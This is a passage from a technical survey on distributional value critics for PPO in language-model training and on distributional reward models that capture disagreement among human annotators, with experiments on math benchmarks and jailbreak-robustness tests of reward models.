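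The difference between one-hot and two-hot is harder to explain. Both possible outcomes lie close to the center of a bin, so the two-hot target puts about 92% of the probability in the nearest bin and 8% in the next. That small change raised average accuracy by 2.7 points, almost as much as replacing MSE with HL-Gauss did. Either a little smoothing has a large effect, or the scores vary considerably from one training run to the next.

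Increasing the smoothing from the usual standard deviation of three quarters of a bin lowered average accuracy to 17.00% at one bin and 16.48% at two bins, both below two-hot. The order of the bins seemed to matter on Atari but probably matters little here, because the targets for failure and success are 84 bins apart and the bins in the middle receive almost no target probability.

### Training runs and other tasks

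*Start Classifying* reports neither the number of training runs nor error bars. Averaging over 256 attempts measures a finished model precisely, but does not show how much the result would change if the model were trained again.

Part of HL-Gauss's lead comes from AIME25, a set of 30 problems. HL-Gauss scored 23.8% there, while the other trained models, including those with wider smoothing, scored between 17.3% and 19.2%. Without AIME25, HL-Gauss's lead over MSE falls from 2.9 points to 2.3, and its lead over two-hot falls from 1.2 points to 0.3.

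In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained a model three times using PPO with an MSE critic, and its average score on six math benchmarks ranged from 50.4% to 51.2%. This range gives a rough idea of the noise between runs. If the noise is similar here, HL-Gauss's lead over MSE is probably real, but its lead over two-hot may not be. Scores on AIME24, a small benchmark, varied more, by 2.3 points.

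Better evidence comes from three other settings in which HL-Gauss also beat MSE:

| Model and task | MSE | HL-Gauss |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, competition math | 15.33% | 17.18% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, math with a tool for running code | 37.45% | 39.15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answering questions with a search engine | 44.91% | 47.13% |

HL-Gauss did better on all five math benchmarks in the first row and on all seven question sets in the last row. In the second row, almost all of the gain came from AIME25.

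These experiments did not include the one-hot, two-hot and two-class controls. The code and search tasks also used wider bins with the same standard deviation, so most of the target probability fell in a single bin. HL-Gauss still helped, which suggests that smoothing may matter less than the main experiment implies. All the models are Qwen models with at most seven billion parameters, so the result may not extend to other or larger models.

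### Better-calibrated predictions

A critic is well calibrated if solutions it gives a 30% chance of success succeed about 30% of the time. The researchers tested calibration on 7,680 partial solutions to AIME24 problems, estimating each one's true chance of success from 256 continuations. HL-Gauss improved the Brier score, the mean squared error of a probability forecast, by 19%. It therefore beat the MSE critic on the kind of error the MSE critic was trained to minimize. This fits the explanation that cross-entropy makes the same values easier to learn.

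The MSE critic was worst on partial solutions that would probably fail. It overestimated their chances, and its Brier score on them was 0.296, against 0.121 for HL-Gauss. This affects the advantages, because an overestimate enlarges the penalty for failure and shrinks the reward for success. The table gives the average advantages on AIME24 at four points in training:

| Training step | MSE, correct answers | MSE, wrong answers | HL-Gauss, correct answers | HL-Gauss, wrong answers |
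|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | +0.777 | −0.104 | +0.670 | −0.226 |
| 90 | +0.512 | −0.404 | +0.527 | −0.360 |
| 150 | +0.312 | −0.538 | +0.472 | −0.403 |
| 300 | +0.227 | −0.597 | +0.458 | −0.466 |

By step 300, the MSE critic's average penalty was 2.6 times its average reward, while the HL-Gauss critic's average penalty and reward were about equal. *Start Classifying* suggests that the imbalance gives rare successes too little reinforcement, but does not claim that this is the only cause of the difference in accuracy.

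A perfect critic's advantages average zero, so if only a fifth of answers are correct, the average reward should be four times the average penalty. Equal rewards and penalties therefore don't by themselves show that a critic is accurate.

PPO's normalization step also removes much of the imbalance. It subtracts the batch's average advantage and divides by the standard deviation. If half the answers are correct, the MSE critic's average advantage at step 300 is −0.185. Subtracting it moves the average for correct answers from +0.227 to +0.412 and the average for incorrect answers from −0.597 to −0.412. After the subtraction, the ratio of average penalty to average reward depends only on the share of correct answers, so both critics would have the same ratio on the same batch. *Start Classifying* says instead that normalization leaves the imbalance in place.

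Normalization does not remove critic errors that vary from one partial solution to another. Apart from the effect of PPO's limits on each update, these errors do not change the average direction of the updates, because the critic makes its prediction before the policy picks the next token. But they do make the updates noisier, so a critic with smaller errors of this kind could speed up learning even if the average advantages were equally balanced.

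The evidence that HL-Gauss reduces these errors is mixed. The advantages at step 300 imply that the MSE critic's predictions averaged 0.77 for correct answers and 0.60 for wrong ones, while HL-Gauss's averaged 0.54 and 0.47. HL-Gauss therefore separated the two groups less. Part of its better calibration may come from lower predictions overall, a difference that normalization would remove. The measurements also come from test problems, whereas PPO learns from predictions on training problems.

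### Which kind of moving target matters

In the math experiments, every target is the final outcome of an answer, so the targets are not bootstrapped as they were on Atari, but the policy still changes. Comparing these results with Farebrother and colleagues' experiments helps to separate the two causes of moving targets:

| Experiment | Policy changes | Targets include the network's predictions | HL-Gauss compared with MSE |
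|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning on Atari | Yes | Yes | Better |
| Offline SARSA on Atari | No | Yes | Most of the advantage disappears |
| PPO on math | Yes | No | Better |

The pattern suggests that the changing policy matters more than bootstrapping. It also shows that HL-Gauss can help even where Q-learning's overestimation is absent, since PPO does not take a maximum over predicted values. But the comparison is indirect because the experiments also differ in their networks, tasks and data.

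A fourth experiment would train critics on final outcomes from a fixed policy. Shan and colleagues did this with MSE critics. They froze an eight-billion-parameter model and trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict its success, ten times at each size. The final error varied sharply between runs and hardly improved with size, so MSE critics can be unreliable even when the policy is fixed. Adding HL-Gauss to this test would show whether its advantage depends on a changing policy.

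Two-hot beat MSE on math but lost to it on Atari. One possible reason is that Atari targets take many values and move between bins during training, whereas the math targets are always 0 or 1. The number of runs is unknown, so the difference could also be due to chance.

### Critics that predict the whole distribution

Other methods train the critic to predict the distribution of returns. *DisPPO*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, does this with quantile regression. It improved on strong existing methods in math, database queries, tool use and preference-based training, with a small training overhead.

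*Beyond Scalar Critics* (Liu, Chen and colleagues) combines categorical and quantile distributions and reports a 24.1% overall improvement over PPO on math. The method also uses the tails of the distribution to adjust the advantages, so the gain may come partly from a different policy update.

Zhu, Xi and colleagues (2025) designed the critic in *DVPO* for unreliable rewards. In their math and science experiments, the reward depends on whether an answer matches the majority of five answers the model gave earlier, and the majority is sometimes wrong. The critic has three output heads, each predicting 200 quantiles, and averages their predictions. Extra loss terms narrow the low end of the distribution, to limit the effect of wrongly negative rewards, and keep the high end wide, to preserve exploration.

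The policy still learns from the mean advantage, so the distribution can help only by changing the means the critic learns, as in C51. One of the extra terms changes them directly by penalizing only means that are too low.

Zhu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *DFPO*, replaced the fixed quantiles with a flow model. This critic starts from random numbers and learns how to move them until they are distributed like the returns. Further loss terms control the tails and keep the paths consistent. Both projects trained Qwen3-8B, and the table gives average accuracy on seven math and science benchmarks after training on science questions:

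| Critic | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Scalar critic in ordinary PPO | 37.34% |
| Quantile regression alone | 36.63% |
| Full DVPO | 39.63% |
| Flow model before most of the extra terms | 38.32% |
| Full DFPO | 40.25% |

Quantile regression alone did slightly worse than the scalar critic, so predicting a distribution was not enough to improve PPO. DVPO's gain came after the other terms were added. About nine tenths of the increase, from 36.63% to 39.63%, came from two small competition tests, AIME24 and AMC23. The flow model did not consistently improve on quantiles. After training on math problems instead, DVPO averaged 39.70% and DFPO 39.34%, while PPO scored just under 35% in both papers.

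Neither project includes a control that separates the effect of the loss function from the effect of modeling the distribution, such as a quantile critic with mean-based targets or HL-Gauss with the same noisy rewards. The published scores also have no error bars.

The largest difference appeared in dialogue, where a learned reward model supplied the scores. PPO's rating fell from 86.26% before reinforcement learning to 61.55% after 1,000 training steps, while DFPO's was 87.31%. DFPO helped there mainly by preventing training from damaging the model.

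Both projects also tested a pessimistic PPO that uses the lowest of several value predictions. It beat ordinary PPO after training on math but did worse after training on science, and in dialogue its outputs were too badly formatted to evaluate. A pessimistic critic therefore does not reliably protect training from unreliable rewards.

### Critics that reason before predicting

Shan and colleagues propose a different remedy. They argue that some value functions are too complex for a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to compute in a single pass. Their critic, GenAC, generates reasoning about a partial solution before rating its chance of success from 0 to 10. The prompt includes the policy's recent success rate to help match the rating to that model's ability.

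GenAC is trained with a reward of one minus the squared error of its prediction. It therefore measures accuracy the same way as the MSE critic, but it uses more computation. In the test with a frozen policy, its error was lower than the ordinary critic's at every model size, fell as the models grew, and varied less between runs. The gap was widest on less familiar problems. On AIME24, the mean squared error was 0.025 for GenAC and 0.052 for the ordinary critic.

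The effect on the policy was smaller. The model trained with GenAC averaged 51.90% on the six math benchmarks in one run, compared with a mean of 50.85% over three runs with the ordinary critic. Each training iteration needed about 2.1 times as much computation as a PPO iteration. No experiment compares GenAC with HL-Gauss, so it is unclear whether the weakness of MSE critics comes mainly from the loss or from too little computation.

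### Predicting a reward and learning what people want

A critic predicts a given reward and does not learn what people want. In most of these experiments, the reward comes from checking answers, so a better critic estimates more accurately how often the policy will pass the check. A model that judges answers well can still be a poor critic, because accurate predictions also depend on how capable the policy is. When Shan and colleagues used GPT-5 as the critic, its mean squared error was 0.129, compared with 0.051 for their trained eight-billion-parameter critic.

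A critic's errors mostly make PPO's updates noisier, but a reward model's errors change what the policy learns to do. If a reward model wrongly favors long answers, an accurate critic will predict high scores for them, and improving the critic would help the policy learn to write them sooner.

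## What comparisons can reveal about a distribution of rewards

On Atari, much of C51's gain seems to have come from its cross-entropy loss, and PPO's critic also improved when HL-Gauss replaced MSE. Reward models trained on comparisons already use cross-entropy, so the case for having them predict a distribution of rewards must rest mainly on other benefits.

### Less room for a better loss

The Bradley–Terry loss depends on Δ, the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. Its gradient with respect to Δ is σ(Δ) − 1, which lies between −1 and 0. The gradient has size 0.73 if the model wrongly scores the chosen response 1 point below the rejected one, and almost exactly 1 if the gap is 10 points. Two of the main explanations for cross-entropy's advantage in games were that it bounds gradients and copes better with moving targets. A reward model trained on comparisons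 has little to gain from either, because its gradients are already bounded and its labels are fixed. This is an inference from the losses, not an experimental result.

HL-Gauss has more room to help when developers would otherwise train on ratings with MSE. Even then, the rating scale limits the errors, since a prediction within a 1 to 5 scale is never off by more than 4. A direct test would train the same model on the same ratings twice, once with MSE and once with HL-Gauss. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) seems to be the closest published work. It trains a reward predictor with a classification loss and MSE together and learns how to weight them, so it does not show what replacing one loss with the other would do.

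Other studies compare regression on ratings with Bradley–Terry training on comparisons. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) used HelpSteer2, which has both kinds of label for the same responses. Regression did much better, but the gap was much smaller for stronger base models. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), the best versions of the two methods scored 92.7 and 93.0 on RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses. Starting Bradley–Terry training from the regression model raised the score to 93.7. MSE therefore does not seem to hurt reward models as it does critics. But these studies do not isolate the effect of the loss, since a rating carries more information than a choice, and the comparison data left out pairs that annotators could not tell apart.

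Graded comparisons carry more information than binary ones, and a reward model can still be trained on them with a cross-entropy loss. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) allows labels between 0 and 1, so 0.75 could mean "slightly better", and its loss reduces to the Bradley–Terry loss when every label is 0 or 1. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trains on seven levels, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". Both methods still give each response a single score.

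When a reward model outputs a single score, training can push its features only along one line, as in a value network with one output. More outputs might produce better features, but the evidence from critics is discouraging, since the one-hot critic was less accurate on average than the MSE critic.

### Hidden context

Disagreement among people is a stronger reason to predict a distribution. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a person's judgment but is not given to the reward model. They write the value of a response *a* as *u*(*a*, *z*), where *z* is the hidden context. If *z* varies at random from one comparison to the next, the probability that *a* beats *b* is

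$$p(a,b) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[O(a,b,z)\big], \qquad O(a,b,z)=\begin{cases}1 & u(a,z)>u(b,z)\\ \tfrac12 & u(a,z)=u(b,z)\\ 0 & u(a,z)<u(b,z)\end{cases}$$

The context could be who the annotator is, which instructions they followed, a fact available to them but not to the model, or a momentary lapse of judgment. The definition covers both mistakes and differences in values.

### Ranking by Borda count

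Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college, is vital to a few users and a minor nuisance to the rest. Suppose that 20% of users gain 10 from a response that includes it and 80% lose 1, compared with a response that leaves it out. The mean gain is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.2, but only 20% of users prefer the response that includes it. A Bradley–Terry model trained on their choices scores that response log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39 relative to the alternative.

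With more than two responses, the ranking follows the Borda count, a rule from voting theory. For *n* responses, it can be written as the average probability of beating each of the others:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b\neq a} p(a,b)$$

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training ranks responses in exactly this order. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give every response any score. The reason is that, at the minimum of the loss, the scores satisfy

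$$\sum_{b\neq a}\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big) = \sum_{b\neq a}p(a,b)$$

for every response *a*. The model's predicted number of wins matches the actual number, so a response that wins more often must have a higher score.

The Borda count can disagree with the mean even when majorities agree with it. In an example from the paper's appendix, the same users judge three responses:

| Response | Value to users | Mean value | Average share of wins |
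|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 for 60% of users, 0 for 40% | 6 | 60% |
| B | 3 for 90% of users, 1 for 10% | 2.8 | 65% |
| C | 2 for everyone | 2 | 25% |

A has by far the highest mean reward and wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. But B beats C so often that B's average win rate is higher than A's, so Bradley–Terry training ranks B first.

Equivalently, the Borda count averages each response's percentile rank across users. Once a response is a user's favorite, its score doesn't depend on how much that user needs it. This hurts the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that giving full weight to the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

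The Borda count also depends on which alternatives are in the data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example with two equally large groups. One values three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and the other values them at 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest mean, and it ranks first if the third makes up 2% of the alternatives. If that share rises to 4%, the first response ranks highest instead. Collecting more data of the same kind does not remove this effect. In the paper's analysis of rewards estimated from 1,519 survey questions, changing how often each option appeared could alter the Borda ranking for 20% of the questions.

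Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda count and the mean rank responses the same way if each response's value varies around its mean by noise that is independent and identically distributed across responses, under a mild condition on the distribution's shape. Careless mistakes might roughly meet these conditions. The grant example does not, because users disagree about one response but not the other.

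The practical effect may be modest. Shirali and colleagues simulated three types of users, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts respectively. An ordinary reward model agreed with the average reward on 89.6% of test pairs. A loss that used only the choices all three types shared raised agreement to 93.9%, but that method requires labels from every type.

### Why more comparisons do not recover the mean

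A different training loss cannot solve the problem in general. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' proof, response A is worth 0 to everyone, while B is worth 3 to half the users and −1 to the other half, for a mean of +1. If B were instead worth 1 and −3, its mean would be −1. Half the users prefer B in both cases, so any algorithm given only their choices must rank the responses the same way each time and be wrong in one case.

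That proof assumes that people always choose the response they value more. If their choices are noisy, comparisons contain some information about strength of preference, because people make fewer mistakes when the difference in value is large. If each user in the grant example chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, 41.5% of choices favor the response, instead of 20%. But the percentage would be the same if every user lost 0.34 from the response. The mean is +1.2 in the first population and −0.34 in the second, and anonymous comparisons cannot distinguish them. Shirali and colleagues prove a version of this result for any continuous model of how people choose.

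*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures how far a method can fall short by its distortion, the ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. The best possible worst-case guarantee is a distortion of about β/2, where β describes how reliably people choose what they value more. The guarantee weakens as β grows, plausibly because highly consistent choices show less about how much people care. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback has a worse guarantee, and none if the responses in a pair are not independent draws from the same distribution.

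In a game, the agent observes the returns themselves. If an action returns 10 a fifth of the time and −1 otherwise, a distributional learner can recover both the probabilities and the mean of 1.2. A comparison shows only which of two values is larger. Ratings are closer to returns. Scores of 1, 1, 5, 5 and 5 from five annotators show the split directly, although people may use the scale differently. Converting ratings into comparisons discards this information.

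### Two models that predict a distribution

The Bradley–Terry model can be read as a distributional model. Suppose a response's value in any comparison is its score plus random noise from a Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve, with the same spread for every response. The difference between two such noise terms has a logistic distribution, which gives the Bradley–Terry formula. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also derives Bradley–Terry as a special case of a model with probabilistic rewards.

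Distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, lets the spread differ. Their mean-and-variance model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation *s* for each response and treats its value as normally distributed. The probability that *a* beats *b* is then

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{s(a)^2+s(b)^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Their categorical model outputs probabilities $q_i$ for ten evenly spaced values $u_i$ from 0 to 1:

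$$P(a \succ b) = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} q_i(a)\,q_j(b)\,w_{ij}, \qquad w_{ij}=\begin{cases}1 & u_i>u_j\\ \tfrac12 & u_i=u_j\\ 0 & u_i<u_j\end{cases}$$

The loss is the same as in Bradley–Terry training, with these probabilities in place of the logistic one.

The categorical model has an output layer like C51's but is trained on much less information. C51 has a target for every probability in its distribution, while the categorical model's loss depends only on the probability that one response beats the other, calculated from their two predicted distributions. Suppose response B is certain to be worth 0.5. The model gives response A a 50% chance of beating B if A is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1, and also if A is certain to be worth 0.5. That comparison cannot show whether A is controversial or merely equal to B.

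Siththaranjan and colleagues also added a small bonus for spread-out probabilities to stabilize the categorical model's training. Some of the spread the model learned may therefore come from the bonus rather than from the data.

### What determines the learned spread

In the mean-and-variance model, if two responses' mean rewards differ by 1 and their total variance is 1, the probability of choosing the one with the higher mean is Φ(1/1), or 84%. If the means differ by 2 and the total variance is 4, the probability is Φ(2/2), also 84%. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all predicted choices unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute spread.

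The categorical model has a fixed range, but its likelihood depends only on the order of the values. A three-value version would fit the data equally well if its middle value were moved from 0.5 to 0.1. A response split evenly between the top and bottom values would still have a mean of 0.5, but the mean of a response certain to have the middle value would fall to 0.1. Ranking responses by their mean therefore depends on where the designer puts the values. Ranking them by a quantile, such as the low one that Siththaranjan and colleagues use in their jailbreak tests, depends only on the order of the values.

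Comparisons can still show which responses have a wider spread than others. Suppose two responses both have a mean of 0 and face the same two opponents, whose means are −1 and +1 and whose variances are 0.5:

| Response | Wins against the weaker opponent | Wins against the stronger opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Variance 0.5 | 84% | 16% |
| Variance 3.5 | 69% | 31% |

Both responses win half their comparisons overall, but the results of the more controversial one depend less on its opponent. Learning this pattern requires comparisons with several opponents. Sun and Shen (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that reward-model datasets compare only a few of the possible pairs. The model therefore has to generalize from similar responses.

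This reading of the pattern also requires the two values in a comparison to vary independently, as both distributional models assume. They may not be independent, because the same person judges both responses. Suppose half the users value A at 0 and B at 1, while the others value A at 10 and B at 11. Everyone prefers B. A model with the correct distributions for A and B that treated them as independent would predict that only 75% prefer B, because it would sometimes pair one user's 10 for A with another user's 1 for B. To fit the unanimous choices, training has to make the distributions narrower than the true ones. The learned spread therefore reflects disagreement about which response is better rather than how widely the value of each response varies.

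*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) drops the independence assumption and lets normally distributed values be correlated. It proves that with three or more responses, infinitely many combinations of means and correlations fit the same pairwise data, even after fixing the scale.

Asking people to pick the best of three responses solves this problem in their model. For example, suppose the values of all three responses have the same mean and variance, and people split 50–50 between any two. If the values are independent, each response is the best a third of the time. If two of the responses are near-copies that always appeal to the same people, the third is the best half the time. Three-way choices still cannot reveal variation that raises or lowers all the values together.

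Separate distributions also omit who holds which view. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, show that this matters when rewards add up over several steps. Suppose steps A and B each give 10 to one of two equal-sized groups and nothing to the other, while step C does the reverse. All three steps have the same distribution of rewards across people, but A followed by B gives one group 20 and the other nothing, and B followed by C gives both groups 10. The researchers see no such problem when judging the risk of a single chatbot response.

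### Asking the same person twice

A 50–50 vote can come from people who are all unsure, from a population with two firm camps, or from indifferent people who were forced to choose. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous votes cannot separate these cases, but that repeated questions and a "no preference" option can:

| Cause of the 50–50 vote | Two different people disagree | One person gives different answers when asked twice | "No preference" answers, if allowed |
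|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is unsure | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two firm camps | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone is indifferent | 50% | 50% | 100% |

A developer can average out the noise if people are unsure, but may need personalized models if they fall into camps with firm preferences. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on simulated data. A real annotator who remembers an earlier answer and repeats it would look more firmly committed than they are.

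Repeated answers measure how much people's choice probabilities differ, and turning that into a spread of rewards takes another assumption. Let *p* be a person's probability of preferring one response to another. Shirali and colleagues estimate the variance of the reward gap across people as

$$V \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\sigma'(\bar\Delta)^2}$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the average reward gap and σ′ is the slope of the logistic function. If half the people gain 1 from a response and half lose 1, the estimate is 0.85 and the true variance is 1. If they gain or lose 3, the estimate is only 3.3 and the true variance is 9. When the average gap is zero, the estimate can never exceed 4, so this method badly understates strong disagreement.

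Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study how to recover the ranking by mean utility. One comparison per person is not enough, however many people take part. If each person compares the same pair *d* times and one option wins *W* of them, they estimate that person's utility gap as

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\big(H_W - H_{d-W}\big), \qquad H_k = 1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1k$$

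with $H_0 = 0$. Four wins out of five give an estimate of 1.08 when β is 1. Averaging over many people then gives the mean gap, with a bias that shrinks exponentially as *d* grows. The number of repeats required grows only with the logarithm of 1/*g*, where *g* is the smallest difference in mean utility that the ranking has to resolve.

Even a few repeats may be hard to get. Aiyer and Shao note that LM Arena, a website where people vote between two chatbots' responses, had collected 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, an average of fewer than three per user.

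Their method also requires a known β, because it infers the strength of a preference from how consistently a person answers. If each person always gives the same answer to the same question, as in Siththaranjan and colleagues' proof, asking again shows which group each person belongs to but not how strong either group's preference is.

### Disagreement and model uncertainty

If 500 of 1,000 annotators prefer a response, the population is split and the estimate of 50% is accurate to within a few percentage points. If one of two annotators prefers it, the estimate is the same, but the true share could be almost anything. More data reduces this uncertainty but doesn't remove disagreement between annotators. Siththaranjan and colleagues state that their models aim to capture only disagreement. As with return distributions in games, a model can predict a narrow distribution even when it has too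 little data.

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, estimate model uncertainty, as do ensembles, which compare the scores of several reward models. They also allow annotators to differ in reliability. An annotator with characteristics *x* prefers response *a* to *b* with probability

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(k(x)\,[r(a)-r(b)]\big)$$

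where *r* is a reward function shared by everyone and *k*(*x*) is the annotator's reliability. If the reward gap is 1, an annotator with a reliability of 2 picks the better response 88% of the time, and one with a reliability of 0.5 does so 62% of the time. A negative reliability means that the annotator tends to pick the worse response.

Only the product of reliability and reward gap affects the choices, so doubling every reliability and halving every reward would fit them equally well. Liu and colleagues address this by including a known baseline in the formula for reliability. This sets the scale only if the learned part of the formula cannot reproduce the baseline. The paper's pseudo-code omits the baseline, which would restore the ambiguity.

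If reward is assumed to be a linear function of known features, a developer can derive confidence intervals for the rewards and use them to test whether one response really scores higher than another or whether the gap could be due to limited data.

| Model | Source of disagreement | What the reported spread measures | With unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | Noise with the same spread for every response | No spread reported | One score per response |
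| Mean-and-variance or categorical | Hidden context | Disagreement | Spread remains |
| Liu and colleagues | Noise and differences in reliability | Model uncertainty | Interval shrinks to zero |

Treating disagreement as unreliability can be a mistake. In the grant example, low-income students prefer the response that includes the grant information because they need it, and the others prefer the response without it. If *x* includes income, a model with one shared reward can fit both groups by giving one of them a negative reliability, as if its members were choosing the worse response. More data would narrow the confidence interval around the shared reward, but that reward would still misrepresent what one group wants.

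## Experiments with distributional reward models

Predicting a distribution could improve a reward model in two ways. Training on the distribution might make the mean score more accurate, or the low end of the distribution might reveal bad responses that the mean doesn't reveal. To separate these effects, an experiment must compare an ordinary model's score, a distributional model's mean, and a low quantile from the same distributional model on the same responses.

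### Helpfulness and harmlessness in one dataset

Siththaranjan and colleagues report all three. They used HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which annotators compared pairs of chatbot responses. Half of the comparisons record which response was more helpful and honest, and the other half record which was more harmless. A model trained on both halves doesn't receive the criterion as input, so the criterion is hidden context.

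The researchers fine-tuned three versions of the language model Llama-2-7B, one with a standard scalar head, one with a mean-and-variance head and one with a categorical head. They tested each version on 187 pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into answering a harmful request. The jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which the model scores the harmful response higher. Helpfulness accuracy is the share of test comparisons in which the model scores higher the response that annotators judged more helpful.

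| Model | Training data | Score used | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | Single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | Single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance | Both | Mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance | Both | 0.01-quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | Mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
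| Categorical | Both | 0.01-quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came entirely from ranking responses by the tail of the predicted distribution. When they ranked responses by the mean instead, both distributional models preferred the harmful response more often than the standard model did.

One of the prompts asks for a Wikipedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The standard model scores the article above a refusal. The mean-and-variance model also gives the article a higher mean, but with a wider distribution, because the article is good by one criterion and bad by the other. The 0.01-quantile of a normal distribution lies 2.33 standard deviations below its mean. If the article has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and the refusal has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, their quantiles are −2.5 and −0.7, so the refusal ranks higher by this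 measure.

The standard model scored the harmful response higher in 47 of the 187 pairs, the risk-averse mean-and-variance model in 38, and the categorical model in 25. With so few pairs, the difference between 47 and 38 could be due to chance, but the drop to 25 is harder to explain that way.

Both risk-averse scores were about two points less accurate on helpfulness than the standard model. The helpfulness test consists mostly of harmless requests, so it would not show whether a risk-averse score also favors refusing questions that only sound dangerous.

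The researchers also had to strengthen the conflict between the criteria in the original data. Most prompts in the harmlessness half were attempts to elicit harmful behavior, so a model could infer the criterion from the prompt. To prevent this, they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the dataset by the opposite criterion. The experiment therefore shows that a low quantile can help when the criterion is hidden. Developers who know which criterion each annotator used can train a separate model for each criterion and combine the scores explicitly.

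### Measuring hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues also used the learned distributions to measure how much hidden context a dataset contains. Their measure is the share of variation in reward that the response itself explains:

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)] + \mathbb{E}[s(a)^2]}$$

Here μ(*a*) and *s*(*a*) are the mean and standard deviation of the distribution predicted for response *a*. If the means have a variance of 1 and the distributions have an average variance of 0.25, *r*² is 0.8 and, under the model, hidden context accounts for the other 20% of the variance.

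| Training data | Mean-and-variance | Categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both models detected the added conflict, although neither was given information about it. Comparisons don't determine the scale of the rewards, but this doesn't affect *r*² in the mean-and-variance model, because doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the ratio unchanged. The value of *r*² still depends on which model is used. On the same helpfulness data, one model attributes 11% of the variation to hidden context and the other 37%, perhaps partly because the categorical model's training favors spread-out probabilities. The measure is therefore better for comparing datasets than for estimating how much people disagree.

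In a synthetic test where the correct spread was known, each alternative was a number between 0 and 1. Everyone valued numbers below 0.8 at face value. Half of the people valued higher numbers at twice their size, and the rest valued them at zero. The distributional models correctly predicted a high variance above 0.8.

### A set of reward functions

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues use many reward functions to represent disagreement, instead of one distribution per response. Their method, Pareto Optimal Preference Learning (POPL), starts with random versions of a reward model's last layer. It goes through the human comparisons in random order and, at each one, keeps only the versions that agree with the human's choice, unless none do. Conflicting comparisons come up in a different order each time, so repeating the process selects versions that suit different groups. The algorithm then adds random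 noise to the selected versions and repeats the selection.

One experiment applied POPL to a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B reward model and ran the same jailbreak test. It also tested Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (B-REx), which samples reward functions that are plausible given the data under the Bradley–Terry model.

| Method | Score used | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPL | Mean over the set | 17.6% | 66.1% |
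| POPL | 10th percentile | 15.0% | 65.7% |
| B-REx | Mean over the set | 28.3% | 67.5% |
| B-REx | 10th percentile | 27.8% | 50.4% |

With POPL, most of the improvement over the standard model's 25.1% came from training, and the tail added only 2.6 points. Better features cannot explain this gain, because POPL changes only the last layer. However, the POPL paper's figures for the standard and distributional models match those of Siththaranjan and colleagues exactly and probably come from their paper. The two projects may have trained their starting models differently.

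Using a low percentile of the reward distribution does not always help. In B-REx, where the spread of the reward distribution represents model uncertainty, using a low percentile barely changed the jailbreak rate and reduced helpfulness accuracy to chance. A low percentile seems to help only if the spread reflects the conflict between criteria.

A set of reward functions also allows personalization. In a version of the synthetic test above, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues picked a function for each group using a few of that group's comparisons. POPL's set contained a good match for each group, but B-REx's had a good match for only one.

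### Quantile reward models

Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, trained a quantile reward model (QRM) on ratings. The model builds on an eight-billion-parameter Llama-3 reward model that had already learned from comparisons, and training has two stages:

1. Linear layers on top of the frozen network learn 19 quantiles for each of 19 attributes, such as helpfulness, correctness and safety. They use the quantile loss described earlier for QR-DQN.
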